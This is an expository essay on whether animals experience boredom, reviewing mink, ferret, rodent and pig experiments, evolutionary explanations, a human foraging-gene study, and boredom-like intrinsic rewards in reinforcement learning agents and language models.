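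In the older experiment, which Burn takes from a 1960 book by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, rats in darkness pressed a lever more and more for flashes of light. This rise would be expected if monotony becomes harder to bear with time. The rats' upbringing seems unlikely to explain it, since that didn't change while they were in the dark.

But besides stimulating a rat, a flash of light lets it check whether there is food or danger nearby, and the longer the rat has gone without looking, the more there may be to see. This resembles Agrawal and colleagues' model, in which the value of checking an option grows with the time since the last check. An experimenter could separate the need for stimulation from the desire to see by giving some rats in the dark a lever that produces only a click. If these rats also press more as time passes, wanting to see can't fully explain the behavior.

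### Fear, familiarity and better things to do

Fear probably does not explain why the enriched mink in the first experiment approached new things more slowly. Enriched housing makes many animals less fearful, which should make them approach more readily. The two groups also showed similar numbers of fearful reactions, such as retreating or screaming. Fear is therefore more likely to hide signs of boredom than to produce them.

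This may explain why rats and mice seem to contradict the mink. *Bored at home?* (Mieske, Hobbiesiefken and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on enriched housing for both species, lists 33 studies of novelty seeking. Enrichment increased novelty seeking in 22 and reduced it in 11, although the boredom account predicts a reduction. However, many of these studies used tests such as the open field, in which an experimenter puts the animal in an unfamiliar arena and records its movements. Fear makes a mouse explore less in such a test, even if it was bored in its home cage.

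Discussing earlier research, Meagher and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should test for boredom in the animal's own cage. They cite studies in which pigs from plain pens explored new objects in their home pens more than pigs from enriched pens did. This is a reasonable defence, but the rodent studies were not designed to test animals this way. Mieske and colleagues conclude that boredom in laboratory animals is measurable, which seems too strong when two thirds of the studies of one proposed sign found the opposite of the predicted effect.

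Familiarity is another possible explanation, since mink that get a new toy every month may find another object less interesting. Meagher and colleagues warn researchers against using test objects that resemble the enrichment. But familiarity probably doesn't explain everything, because the test stimuli also included a puff of air, which has little in common with a rubber dog toy.

Enriched mink may also have left the candle early because they wanted to return to the water. Meagher and Mason skipped a test if the water and toys distracted an enriched mink from coming back to its home cage, but a mink that did come back might still have wanted to leave again. In that case, the difference between the groups would reflect the enriched mink's attractive alternatives rather than boredom in the others. Researchers could close the tunnel some time before each test, but not so long before that the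 enriched mink also became bored.

The field most needs a set of things that animals clearly dislike but can still choose to investigate. To develop one, Hintze and colleagues tested 20 weaned piglets and 19 young female pigs. Each pig spent three minutes in a runway with each of twelve things, including silage, peat mixed with corn, a mirror, a green rectangle and recordings of other pigs. After the first minute, a door opened to another room so the pig could move further away. Piglets and older pigs differed on some measures, so a set that works at one age may not work at another.

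The study did not compare pigs from bare and enriched housing, so it does not yet show whether pigs in bare pens are bored. But nearly half of the original categories were wrong, so researchers who relied on them in a boredom test could easily have mistaken an interest in rewards for an interest in everything.

### Burn's list of signs

Burn thinks a bored animal should show interest in new things, avoid monotony when it can, alternate between drowsiness and restlessness, and behave as if time were passing slowly. She would look for several of these signs together in a monotonous setting.

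| Proposed sign | Evidence from animals |
|---|---|
| Works to avoid monotony | Mink pushed heavier doors to reach new objects than to reach an empty compartment |
| Seeks stimulation of any kind | Mink in plain cages and ferrets without playtime touched some things for longer |
| Restlessness | One orang-utan scratched itself more and was more destructive when it had to wait longer for a reward |
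| Lying awake | More common in ferrets without playtime and in plain-caged mink, but not in the second mink experiment |
| Poor sleep | Rats in standard cages slept less than rats in enriched ones |
| Yawning | Lions and mandrills yawned most when they were awake but inactive |
| Lower levels of stress hormones | Pigs in barren pens had less cortisol in their saliva than pigs in larger pens with straw |
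| Time seems to pass slowly | Burn cites no direct test of monotony |

Most of these findings come from studies that were not about boredom, and they may have other explanations. The mink that pushed heavier doors may have wanted the new objects without minding the empty compartment.

Researchers usually take low cortisol as a sign that an animal is doing well, but Burn predicts that boredom might also lower stress hormones, since they tend to rise with arousal and so might fall during monotony. However, Meagher and Mason cite evidence that long-term enrichment reduces physiological stress in mink. Perhaps plain cages cause other stress that hides the effect of boredom. Until researchers can separate the two, they can't tell from cortisol levels whether an animal is bored.

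The sense of time looks more promising because an animal's behaviour can reveal it fairly directly. Researchers have trained starlings to expect a reward after a fixed interval, and the birds start pecking a key as the moment approaches. If time drags for a bored starling, it should start pecking too early. In another method, an animal learns one response to a short signal and another to a long signal, and the researcher then tries signals of intermediate length. Burn predicts that monotony will produce more "short" responses. This prediction seems reversed, because an intermediate signal should feel long if time drags.

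Burn recommends trying such tests on people first, since they can also say whether they are bored. People often find that time drags while they are bored but later remember the dull period as short, because little happened. The result of a test might therefore depend on when the animal has to respond. Mieske and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether monotony changes the sense of time in rats or mice.

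Alternation between drowsiness and restlessness is also largely untested. Researchers usually report the total time an animal spent on each activity, and Heslop (2024), in *Development of a theoretical approach for investigating the occurrence of boredom*, objects that these totals don't show when the animal switched between them. Suppose two ferrets each spend 30 minutes of an hour lying awake and 30 minutes scratching at the walls. One might switch every few minutes, as Burn predicts for a bored animal, while the other scratches for half an hour and then gives up. Heslop designed an experiment to record how rats respond to a monotonous task from moment to moment, but could complete it with only one rat.

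Pet owners see more of these patterns than experimenters do. In *Pet Owner Perception of Ferret Boredom and Consequences for Housing, Husbandry* (Dancer, Díez-León and colleagues, 2022), 93% of 621 ferret owners said that ferrets could be bored. They thought that scratching at the enclosure walls and sleeping more than usual best distinguished boredom from other states. Neither sign matches the experiments very well. The ferrets in Burn and colleagues' study slept less without playtime, and in the first mink experiment, scratching at the walls had no relation to interest in new things. Owners may be right about their own ferrets, since an animal could sleep more in total and still sleep badly. But they may also be choosing the behaviour they would expect from a bored person.

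### What a cage can show

These experiments make it fairly likely that monotonous housing increases the desire for stimulation in mink and ferrets. Both belong to the weasel family, so the results may not apply widely. Heslop argues that a species' evolutionary history should affect whether it finds monotony unpleasant at all, and Burn notes that there is no reason to think a giant panda is bored when it eats bamboo all day.

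Captivity is useful for studying boredom because researchers can control an animal's surroundings. They can keep the surroundings the same for weeks, then change one thing and watch what happens. They can't do this with a wild mink, because it would leave.

The supposed function of boredom is to make an animal leave an unrewarding activity, but none of the mink, ferret or pig experiments tested whether bored animals leave a worsening food source at a better time than animals that aren't bored. The experiments offered things to investigate, such as a glove, that provided no food. In the wild, the same readiness to approach anything new might lead an animal to food or to a real bobcat. The experiments therefore can't show whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

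Farm animals may also differ from their wild relatives. Some Scandinavian farms breed from mink that explore a stick instead of fearing or attacking it, and Meagher and colleagues worry that this accidentally favours mink that bore easily. If so, farmed mink's strong reactions to monotony could come partly from recent breeding as well as from evolution in the wild.

The same breeding could help test whether boredom is heritable. Researchers could raise mink from exploratory and less exploratory lines in identical plain cages, and foster some of the young with mothers from the other line. If the exploratory line still took more interest in everything, and lost that extra interest when its housing improved, this would suggest that mink can inherit a tendency to become bored. To learn whether the tendency helps mink survive, researchers would have to study them outside the cage, for example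 by testing animals before releasing them and then recording how far they travel, how well they feed and how many young they raise.

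## Whether boredom serves food, mating and territory

Mink in plain cages approached gloves and scented candles, which would do little to help a wild mink survive. Boredom could still have evolved because it usually led animals to things that did help, such as food, mates or new territory. Animals often turn away from a food, mate or home they have had for a long time, but each case also has a narrower explanation that applies only to feeding, mating or leaving home. Boredom differs from these explanations in that a bored animal wants almost anything new, not only the thing it lacks.

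### Food

Burn's example of rats tiring of their preferred food comes from Galef and Whiskin (2003), *Preference for Novel Flavors in Adult Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*. But Galef and Whiskin describe their two diets as roughly equal in palatability, so the rats gave up very little by switching. Once the rats could choose, they ate relatively less of their old diet for three days. The effect was as strong as an aversion to a food that had made them ill.

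Boredom would explain why the rats switched to the new diet, but not why they went on avoiding the old one for days after they had both and their food was no longer monotonous. This looks more like a reduced liking for one food than a general wish for something different. The effect was also no stronger when the two diets were less alike, although one might expect a bored rat to prefer a bigger change. It did require the rats to eat the first diet continuously, which fits both boredom and satiety.

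The rats may instead have been balancing their diet. Galef and Whiskin (2005), in *Differences Between Golden Hamsters (Mesocricetus auratus) and Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, suggest that such a response could help animals with broad diets when no single food contains everything they need. The rats in that study had been eating a nutritious diet, so they had no obvious deficiency to correct. They may follow a simple rule that could evolve for feeding alone, such as eating less of whatever they have eaten for several days. Their preference for the diet was still reduced one day after they stopped eating it but not after three days, whereas hamsters in an earlier experiment still showed the reduction after three.

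Burn suggests that boredom prompts omnivores to sample new foods. Wild rats, at least, sample them cautiously. In the field study *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, rats approached and investigated a new food much more often than a familiar one, but took longer to carry it off, especially on the first day. They were free to go elsewhere, so their interest in the new food could arise without boredom.

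An experiment on laboratory rats comes closer to testing whether monotonous feeding makes an animal want to leave. In *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task*, Burn, Ng and Parker (2025) had 20 rats dig for food in ten two-minute trials. The flavour, the digging material and the objects marking the food changed on every trial in one session and stayed the same in another. The rats had learned to use a box as an exit. During the last four minutes of the monotonous session, they touched it 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied session.

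The rats kept eating in nearly every session, so satiety doesn't easily explain why they touched the exit more. But exit touching was the only one of more than a dozen measures that clearly differed, and the difference could be due to chance. The three rats that jumped out of the arena were all doing the varied version.

### Mating

A male that has stopped mating with one female often starts again when a new female appears. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect, and *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* lists rats, voles, cats, sheep and hamsters among the animals that show it. The effect looks like boredom with a partner, but it could also be habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus while still responding to others.

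Male rats ejaculate about seven times before they stop, according to *The endogenous cannabinoid system modulates male sexual behavior expression*, and about 70% show no sexual activity with a receptive female 24 hours later. *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* attributes this to reduced motivation, not fatigue, and puts full recovery at 3 to 15 days. Boredom with mating should fade after the male has done something else for a while, so such a long recovery suggests a separate control on sexual motivation. That control may be useful in itself, because the harms of another mating can outweigh the benefits.

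It is also unclear how the Coolidge effect helps a male rat reproduce. When sexually satiated males mated with a new female, researchers found no sperm in her reproductive tract, and these males impregnated fewer females than rested males did. Satiated males may instead reduce a rival's chances of fathering young. They dislodge the plug left by a previous male, and in one experiment no recently mated female gave birth after mating with a satiated male. If this is the main benefit, the effect has more to do with competition between males than with escaping monotony.

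The effect also occurs in at least one species of snail, in which every animal is both male and female. Koene and Ter Maat (2007), in *Coolidge effect in pond snails*, found that after mating, these snails were no longer motivated to inseminate the same partner but would inseminate a new one. Their male motivation depends on the amount of seminal fluid in the prostate gland, which the brain detects through a nerve. By contrast, Häderer, Werminghausen and colleagues (2009), in *No effect of mate novelty on sexual motivation in the freshwater snail*, found that in another species, a new partner did not affect whether the snails mated again, how soon or for how long.

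Häderer and colleagues treat the Coolidge effect as a way for males to save sperm, which take resources to produce, for the matings most likely to produce offspring. The value of a new partner could differ between the two species, and this might explain their different results, which a general dislike of monotony doesn't.

To distinguish boredom from habituation, researchers could give a sexually satiated rat something new other than a mate, such as an unfamiliar tunnel. If it explored the tunnel more eagerly than a rested rat did, habituation to one female would not fully explain its behaviour.

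### Leaving home

Burn's proposal that boredom helps drive adolescents out of their birthplace has the least evidence. She cites no study of dispersal, which is an animal's move from its birthplace to the place where it breeds. Her best indirect evidence is that adolescent rodents take risks and seek novelty.

Boredom could be part of what makes young animals disperse, and this is compatible with the explanations biologists usually give. One is that a young animal that leaves avoids competing with its relatives for food and mates, and avoids breeding with them. Boredom could be part of the mechanism that gets it to leave. Another is that hormones prompt it to go, and they could do so by making it easier to bore.

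But boredom doesn't explain some patterns that the other accounts do. In many mammals, males are more likely to leave home, while in many birds, females are. Avoiding inbreeding is a reason for one sex to leave while the other stays, and competition may determine which one leaves. Boredom would explain the pattern only if male mammals and female birds got bored more easily than the opposite sex.

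Researchers could test these explanations in the field by regularly putting new but useless objects and scents into some home ranges and extra food into others. If boredom makes young animals leave, the objects and scents should delay their departure even when the number of relatives and rivals is the same. If competition for food makes them leave, only the extra food should delay them. If they leave to avoid inbreeding, neither addition should matter much, but they should stay longer when no close relatives of the opposite sex are present.

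### Which species should bore easily

Burn also proposes that boredom might keep an animal alert enough to learn, encourage it to invent new behaviour, and keep it flexible enough to cope when its surroundings change. As possible evidence, she mentions that captive rooks use tools, although wild rooks are not known to. She thinks this could be a creative response to monotony. But captive rooks also have spare time, safety and plenty of human objects to work with. Burn suggests checking whether signs of boredom appear just before an animal does something new.

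If boredom encourages exploration, it should be strongest in generalist species, which can use many foods or habitats and so have more to gain from it. Burn reports that generalists do tend to be more attracted to novelty and more innovative. They also seem to be the ones that seek even unpleasant stimulation when kept in bare cages.

This is encouraging for her hypothesis, but an animal could enjoy new things without being bored in their absence. Generalists can also be wary of new things, as the wild rats were of new food. A better measure would compare each species' interest in new things after living in a plain cage with its interest after living in an enriched one. This would separate its response to monotony from its usual curiosity.

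The comparison would also have to account for how closely the species are related. Ten related rodent species might all have inherited a broad diet and a dislike of monotony from one ancestor, in which case they would provide only one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if diet and how easily the animals became bored had changed together in many separate branches of the family tree.

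### A foraging gene in flies and people

Natural selection can act on boredom only if animals inherit some of the differences in how easily they become bored. In fruit flies, differences in a gene called *foraging* largely explain why some flies, known as rovers, explore widely while others, known as sitters, keep to the edge of an enclosure even after 24 hours without food. These differences in exploration may not reflect differences in how easily the flies become bored.

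In *Self-regulation and the foraging gene (PRKG1) in humans* (2019), Struk, Mugon and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in people. They compared students with two copies of variant A, two copies of variant C, or one of each. A questionnaire measured how much the students preferred to get on with things (which psychologists call "locomotion") or to weigh up the alternatives first ("assessment").

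In a first sample of 153 students, those with two A copies leaned more towards assessment, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.067). The difference was clearer in a second sample of 437 students (P = 0.007), although the variants accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their scores.

Students in the second sample also played a foraging game, swiping across a touch screen to pick as many berries as they could from a virtual field in five minutes. When the berries were spread evenly, students with two A copies were more likely to keep to the edge of the field, as sitter flies do. The table includes their results in a second field, where the berries grew in patches.

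| Average for each group | Two A copies | One of each | Two C copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score (lower means more assessment) | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Size of berries picked | 6.64 | 6.68 | 6.73 |
| Berries in view when stopping to pick | 2.06 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Total berries picked | 147 | 153 | 149 |

Students with two A copies were slightly more willing to stop for a few small berries, and so made more use of what was nearby. But the differences in total berries collected could be due to chance, so the game doesn't show that either style works better.

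Struk and colleagues did not test whether the variants were linked to boredom. That link comes from earlier research, in which boredom-prone people scored lower on locomotion and higher on assessment. Taken at face value, these scores make them resemble sitters, which explore less. This fits Danckert's description of people who ruminate on their options without starting anything, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if being prone to boredom made people explore. The argument is also indirect, since two traits that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other.

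*The Golden Age of Behavior Genetics* (2022) says that studies linking a single chosen gene to complex behaviour have mostly fallen out of favour among behaviour geneticists. Struk and colleagues accept that many genes influence how people pursue goals. They think risk tolerance may underlie the two foraging styles. According to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Matthias Sutter is co-author of large-scale study published in Nature Genetics*, thousands or even millions of genetic variants are expected to be relevant to risk tolerance.

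Lyon and colleagues criticised the study, and Sokolowski, Scholer and Danckert (2019) answered in *Reply to Lyon et al* that they had tested a specific hypothesis. This is a fair point, because the fly research gave them a reason to choose this gene. The A variant is also associated with lower activity of the gene in part of the human brain, and the gene is less active in sitter flies too.

But even a secure link would not show that the gene works through boredom. Anreiter and Sokolowski (2018), in *Deciphering pleiotropy*, say that the gene influences many behaviours in flies. *The Drosophila foraging Gene Mediates Adult Plasticity and Gene–Environment Interactions* also reports effects on metabolism, so a fly might roam because of how its body uses food.

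### Boredom on a full stomach

The clearest signs of boredom come from captive animals with plenty to eat, whereas one might expect hungry animals to show it most if it evolved mainly to help animals find food. In MPR News' *Dogs and pigs get bored, too*, Burn says that perhaps almost any animal can become bored if its other needs are met and it has nothing relevant to do. A grazing animal would happily graze all day, but if its owner gives it concentrated food, it is soon full and has nothing to do. If she is right, an animal's circumstances may matter more than whether its species is a generalist.

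The pattern may partly reflect where researchers study boredom, because captive animals usually have enough food. Hunger and fear could also hide boredom in the wild.

Burn and colleagues describe two cases in which animals seemed to want something other than food. Parrots that had learned a task reached for the food rewards less and less often and played with the apparatus instead. Rhesus macaques that had mastered a button-pressing task began making mistakes that triggered a 30-minute break, especially when they were full or rewards were scarce. The monkeys may have stopped wanting the rewards. That explanation fits the parrots less well because they found something else to do, although the study was not designed to test for boredom.

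More plausibly, boredom makes animals seek information or something to engage them, which indirectly helps them meet their other needs. Hunger already makes an animal look for food, and sexual motivation makes it look for a mate. Boredom could help when neither is pressing, by leading a well-fed animal to find another source of food before it needs one.

Suppose an animal that explores has a 10% chance each day of finding a second food source. After 30 days of exploring, it has a 96% chance of having found one. If the usual food then runs out, an animal that hasn't explored must start looking, and if its body fat can last five days, it has only a 41% chance of finding food in time.

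But if predators kill 0.2% of explorers a day, about 6% die within the 30 days. Leaving aside the small risk during the final search, exploring improves an animal's chance of survival only if the usual food has more than about a 10% chance of running out. Boredom that prompted this kind of exploration would therefore improve survival in a changeable habitat but reduce it in a stable one.

This view also predicts that hunger reduces an animal's interest in useless things. A hungry mink should ignore a scented candle and look for food. If boredom were directly part of the search for food, hunger should make the mink more willing to investigate the candle as well. Researchers could test this by comparing the same mink shortly before and after a meal.

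### Adaptation or by-product

Boredom may instead be a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. Habituation saves an animal from reacting to harmless things over and over, and a strong motivation for reward keeps it looking for food and mates. In a bare cage, an animal with both traits would soon stop responding to its surroundings while still wanting something to do. It might feel bored even if boredom had never helped its ancestors.

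One objection is that this account doesn't explain why boredom is unpleasant, since an animal with nothing to respond to could rest. But unmet motivation often feels bad, as hunger does, so the unpleasantness of boredom may not need a separate explanation.

If boredom is only a by-product, how easily an animal becomes bored should depend on how quickly it habituates and how strongly it seeks rewards. If boredom is an adaptation, this should also depend on how much the animal benefits from exploring. Animals might then become bored more easily where food supplies change often and less easily where predators are common, even between populations that habituate equally quickly and seek rewards equally strongly.

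Mild boredom could be common but brief in the wild if it makes animals move on before monotony becomes severe. Another possibility is that boredom is too rare in the wild for natural selection to have shaped it, because wild animals usually have something to do. Burn makes a similar point about the brain damage that extreme monotony causes in captivity, which natural selection is unlikely to have prevented because wild animals hardly ever suffer it. Even good evidence that wild animals are rarely very bored would fit both accounts of boredom.

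The by-product account has an advantage because it assumes only traits that many animals are already known to have. The experiments on food and mating also give little support to the idea that boredom evolved to serve those needs, because narrower mechanisms can explain most of the results. The best remaining case for adaptation is that boredom encourages exploration in general, but this is mostly an argument about what would be useful.

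Researchers could decide between the two accounts by running a test-and-release study, like the one suggested for mink, on wild animals with known parents over several generations, in places that differ in how often the food supply changes. They would have to test how easily each animal becomes bored and separately measure its boldness, activity, appetite for reward and speed of habituation.

If boredom is an adaptation for exploration, easily bored animals should have more surviving young in changeable places and fewer in stable or dangerous ones, even after researchers account for the other traits. Their young should also become bored easily. Biologists can estimate the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation:

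R = h² × S

S is how far the animals that breed differ from the average of their generation, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the expected change in the next generation. If parents are 0.3 standard deviations more easily bored than their generation's average and a third of the variation is heritable, their young should be about 0.1 standard deviations above that average.

Selection may have worked differently in the past, so researchers would also need to compare closely related species. If boredom evolved because it encouraged exploration, species from more changeable habitats should become bored more easily.

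## Artificial learners built with a boredom term

Researchers can add a rule to a learning program that makes familiar things less attractive, then delete the rule and compare how well the program learns with and without it. This is close to an experiment that nobody can do on a mink, which is to remove its boredom and see how it copes.

### Rewards an agent gives itself

Most reinforcement learners get their reward from a task, such as a point for reaching the end of a maze. Until an agent first gets there, its reward is always zero, so it can't tell good moves from bad ones. Suppose the maze is a corridor and the agent starts at the closed end, stepping forwards or backwards at random. On average it needs n² steps to cross a corridor n steps long, which is 25 for a corridor of five steps and 10,000 for one of 100. An agent that kept walking forwards would cross the longer corridor in 100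 steps.

An intrinsic reward is a reward that a learning system gives itself, for example for reaching somewhere new, on top of any reward for its task. It gives the agent a reason to continue down the corridor before it has found the prize. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes this as directed exploration, in contrast to choosing actions at random. It also cites 1990 work by Mozer and Bachrach, who found that random exploration was good enough when there were few possible situations, as there are in the five-step corridor.

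### Rewarding error, then rewarding progress

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a world model, which predicts what will follow each action, and a controller, which chooses the actions. In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a mistake, so the controller would seek out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned, its mistakes there and the resulting reward would shrink, and the controller would get "bored" and go elsewhere.

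This works only if the model can learn. Suppose an agent can choose among an activity it has mastered, one that is pure noise, and one it can learn.

| Activity | Error before a round of practice | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.20** |

An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks out random noise and never gets bored with it, because the noise is unpredictable and the error never falls. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after an agent that stays in front of a television showing random static.

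Schmidhuber's 1991 design instead rewarded the controller for learning progress, measured as the fall in the world model's errors. This agent picks the learnable activity. If its error there falls from 0.80 to 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.28 and then stops falling, its reward in successive rounds is 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. If a harder activity offers steady progress of 0.08 a round, the agent should switch after three rounds, much as a forager leaves a patch that is running down. It therefore learns easy things first and turns to harder ones when its progress on the easy ones slows.

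To work out its progress, the agent needs a third part, a confidence module that estimates how large the world model's error will be in each situation. Each step goes as follows:

1. The controller usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one.
2. The world model predicts the result, the agent acts, and the world model corrects itself.
3. The confidence module updates its estimate of the world model's error.
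4. The agent adds the fall in expected error to any reward from the task:

   r = r_task + (expected error before − expected error after)

5. The agent uses r to correct its estimate of the action's value, with a rule like the one for Q(s, a) given earlier.

The learning procedure makes no distinction between the two kinds of reward.

Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world with 100 states, where some of the world's reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. In the best case, the world model's error in predicting the rule-based reactions fell ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the places where its predictions could still improve. This comparison was with random exploration rather than the earlier design, so it doesn't directly show that rewarding progress works better than rewarding error.

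In a later overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) explains how an agent can expect progress in places it has never been. In his example, every red box contains a new pattern that the agent can easily learn and every blue box contains noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next red box. He also says that infants get bored with what they understand well and what they don't understand at all. This resembles the finding that tasks bore people when they are too easy or too hard, but he is illustrating his theory, not testing it on infants.

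### The trouble with measuring progress

Progress is harder to measure than error. Suppose the noise in the table makes the agent guess wrong nine times in ten. Through luck alone, its error rate in a batch of ten guesses will typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.09, and the error rates of two batches will differ by about 0.13. Noise can therefore appear to produce nearly as much progress as the learnable activity, where the real progress was 0.20. With batches of 100 guesses, the typical difference between batches drops to 0.04, but after 200 guesses the agent may have little left to learn from the learnable activity.

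Schmidhuber's rule counts a rise in expected error as a negative reward, so lucky and unlucky runs cancel out over time. In the overview, he adds that the agent should test its old and new models on the same data. Otherwise, an agent that moved from a hard activity to an easy one would seem to have improved without learning anything.

A slow start causes a different problem. If an activity takes 50 rounds of practice before the error begins to fall, an agent rewarded only for recent progress can't tell it from noise until then. The agent will give up on it, as a student might give up on a language after two weeks. The agent has only its own record of errors to go by, so it can't be told, as the student can, that progress will come later.

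### Boredom and curiosity in one learning rule

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built a system in which boredom and curiosity have separate roles. They compare it to a game of catch. The thrower chooses actions and knows what each will do. The catcher tries to predict where the ball will land without being told which action the thrower chose. The thrower gets a reward when the catcher improves, so once the catcher can predict every throw, the reward stops and the thrower has to try something new. The catcher's learning represents boredom, and the thrower's search for new throws represents curiosity.

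The catcher's remaining ignorance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions, one made with knowledge of the action and one without:

L = D_KL[P(next state | action, state) ‖ Q(next state | state)]

The thrower's reward is the amount by which L falls when the catcher learns:

R = L before − L after

Suppose there are only two throws, left and right, and the thrower always hits its target. L is then −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the catcher gave to the side where the ball landed. The catcher starts at 0.5 for each side, and each throw raises its estimate for the side that was hit by 0.2. The first throw to the left raises q from 0.5 to 0.7 and earns 0.49 bits. The second raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 and earns 0.36. A third could earn at most 0.15, because q is already 0.9. After the two throws to the left, the catcher gives the right side a probability of only 0.1,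 so a throw to the right would raise q from 0.1 to 0.3 and earn 1.58 bits, more than three times what it would have earned at the start.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on an agent moving around a square, where one point attracted the agent and several others repelled it. The environment had no randomness and gave no external reward. Each agent gathered experience for 30,000 steps, then went over its stored experience without acting. They then measured how well it predicted movements from all over the square, including places it could hardly reach. They ran each version 128 times.

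| Version | Where its reward came from | Average final error |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | The catcher's improvement | 1.24% |
| Learning progress | The improvement in its own predictions | 1.29% |
| Borrowed rewards | Rewards that boredom agents had received at the same point in their runs | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | Random numbers with an average of zero | 1.63% |
| Random actions | None | 22.1% |

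A model that learned from evenly spread data, without having to explore, had an error of 0.84%.

The boredom agent did best, but it beat the learning-progress agent by only 0.05 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, and the test statistic implies that a randomly chosen run of the boredom agent beat a randomly chosen run of the learning-progress agent about 64% of the time. Yu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that agents with boredom consistently outperformed the others. The learning-progress agent also loses interest in what it has learned, as Schmidhuber's does, so this was a comparison between two kinds of boredom.

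The lower half of the table is a bigger problem for the conclusion. The agent with random rewards improved on random actions by about 98% as much as the boredom agent did, although its rewards had nothing to do with what it learned. An agent acting at random tended to get stuck at the point that pulled it in. Perhaps random rewards made the agent favour some actions by accident, and pushing steadily in one direction was enough to escape. If so, most of the benefit in this square came from persistence, which is almost the opposite of boredom.

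The agent given borrowed rewards raises a similar doubt. Its rewards were about the right size for each stage of learning but did not depend on what it had just done, yet it came within 0.06 points of the boredom agent. It also lacked the part that plans ahead, so the two agents differed in more than their rewards. A harder environment might show clearer differences between the versions, and a noisy one would show whether the catcher protects an agent from the noisy television.

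### A map that shrinks where the agent has been

In *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022) put the boredom term in the agent's map of its surroundings. The agent learns to place each location on a flat map so that locations a few steps apart are close together. It then chooses a direction on the map, follows it for a fixed number of steps, and chooses again. Its reward is the distance on the map between its starting and ending points.

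An agent like this could easily get into a rut, since the farthest place it knows is always the most rewarding. The boredom term prevents this by shortening the routes that the agent has practised. For a route through locations s₀ to s_c, the term is

B = Σ ‖φ(s_k) − φ(s_{k+1})‖

where φ(s) is the position of location s on the map. The agent adjusts its map to make B small, while another term keeps different locations from collapsing into a single point.

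Suppose the far end of one corridor is 10 units away on the map and the explored part of a second corridor reaches only 6. The agent keeps going to the end of the first. If each trip shortens the first corridor on the map by 10%, it is down to 5.9 after five trips. The second corridor is then the better choice, and the agent explores further along it.

Erraqabi and colleagues tried this in three mazes on a grid, each with a fixed starting point and no reward from outside. With the boredom term, the agent explored all of them. When they removed the term, the agent did the following:

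- In a T-shaped maze of 40 by 30 squares, it explored one of the two branches and ignored the other.
- In a U-shaped maze of 30 by 30, it stopped at the end of the first corridor.
- In a set of four rooms on a grid of 21 by 21, it stopped after the second room.

This comparison is closer to the mink experiment that nobody can do, because the two versions of the agent differed only in the boredom term. But Erraqabi and colleagues present the result in pictures of the agent's maps, and don't report how much of each maze the agent covered or how much that coverage varied between runs.

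Besides preventing repetition, the boredom term improves the agent's map. In another test, the agent could start anywhere, so it no longer had to explore. Without the term, its map still put some places in the wrong order. In the U-shaped maze, for instance, the end appeared closer to the start than the second corner did, although the agent has to pass that corner to reach the end. Part of the benefit in exploration may therefore come from the better map. To separate the two effects, researchers could leave the map unchanged and subtract a penalty for recently used routes directly from the reward.

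The full method also did well when outside reward was rare. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a U-shaped maze and got a reward only if it reached the goal. The skills it had learned with this method helped it succeed quickly, while skills from two other methods did not. The comparison was based on five runs, and because it tested whole methods, it doesn't show how much the boredom term contributed.

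### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A model might write several answers to a maths problem and get a reward for each correct one. If it never writes a correct answer, it has nothing to learn from. Some researchers have therefore added curiosity rewards.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) criticises several of these. In Dai and colleagues' Curiosity-Driven Exploration (2025), a model gets a bonus for answers with high perplexity, which measures how improbable the words are according to the model. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives each word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives each word one tenth. As training makes an unusual kind of answer more likely, its perplexity and bonus fall. This too reduces the reward for what is familiar, which here is the model's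 own way of writing.

Amayuelas and colleagues object that such a bonus encourages varied output without requiring the model to learn anything about the world. They accept that variety has uses, such as widening a search and making it more robust. The disagreement is partly about the use of the word "curiosity", but it is also practical. A string of random words would have very high perplexity, so unless the designers restrict the bonus, for example to correct answers, the model could earn it by generating noise, as in the noisy television problem.

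Other systems reward discoveries about the outside world. In WorldLLM (2025), by Levy and colleagues, a language model keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its environment responds, and the system seeks out actions whose results those hypotheses predict badly. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, rewarding prediction error, the older design, worked best in that environment, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was difficult to estimate. This fits the calculation above about batches of guesses, and it suggests that the noisy television is a serious problem only where there is enough noise to trap the agent.

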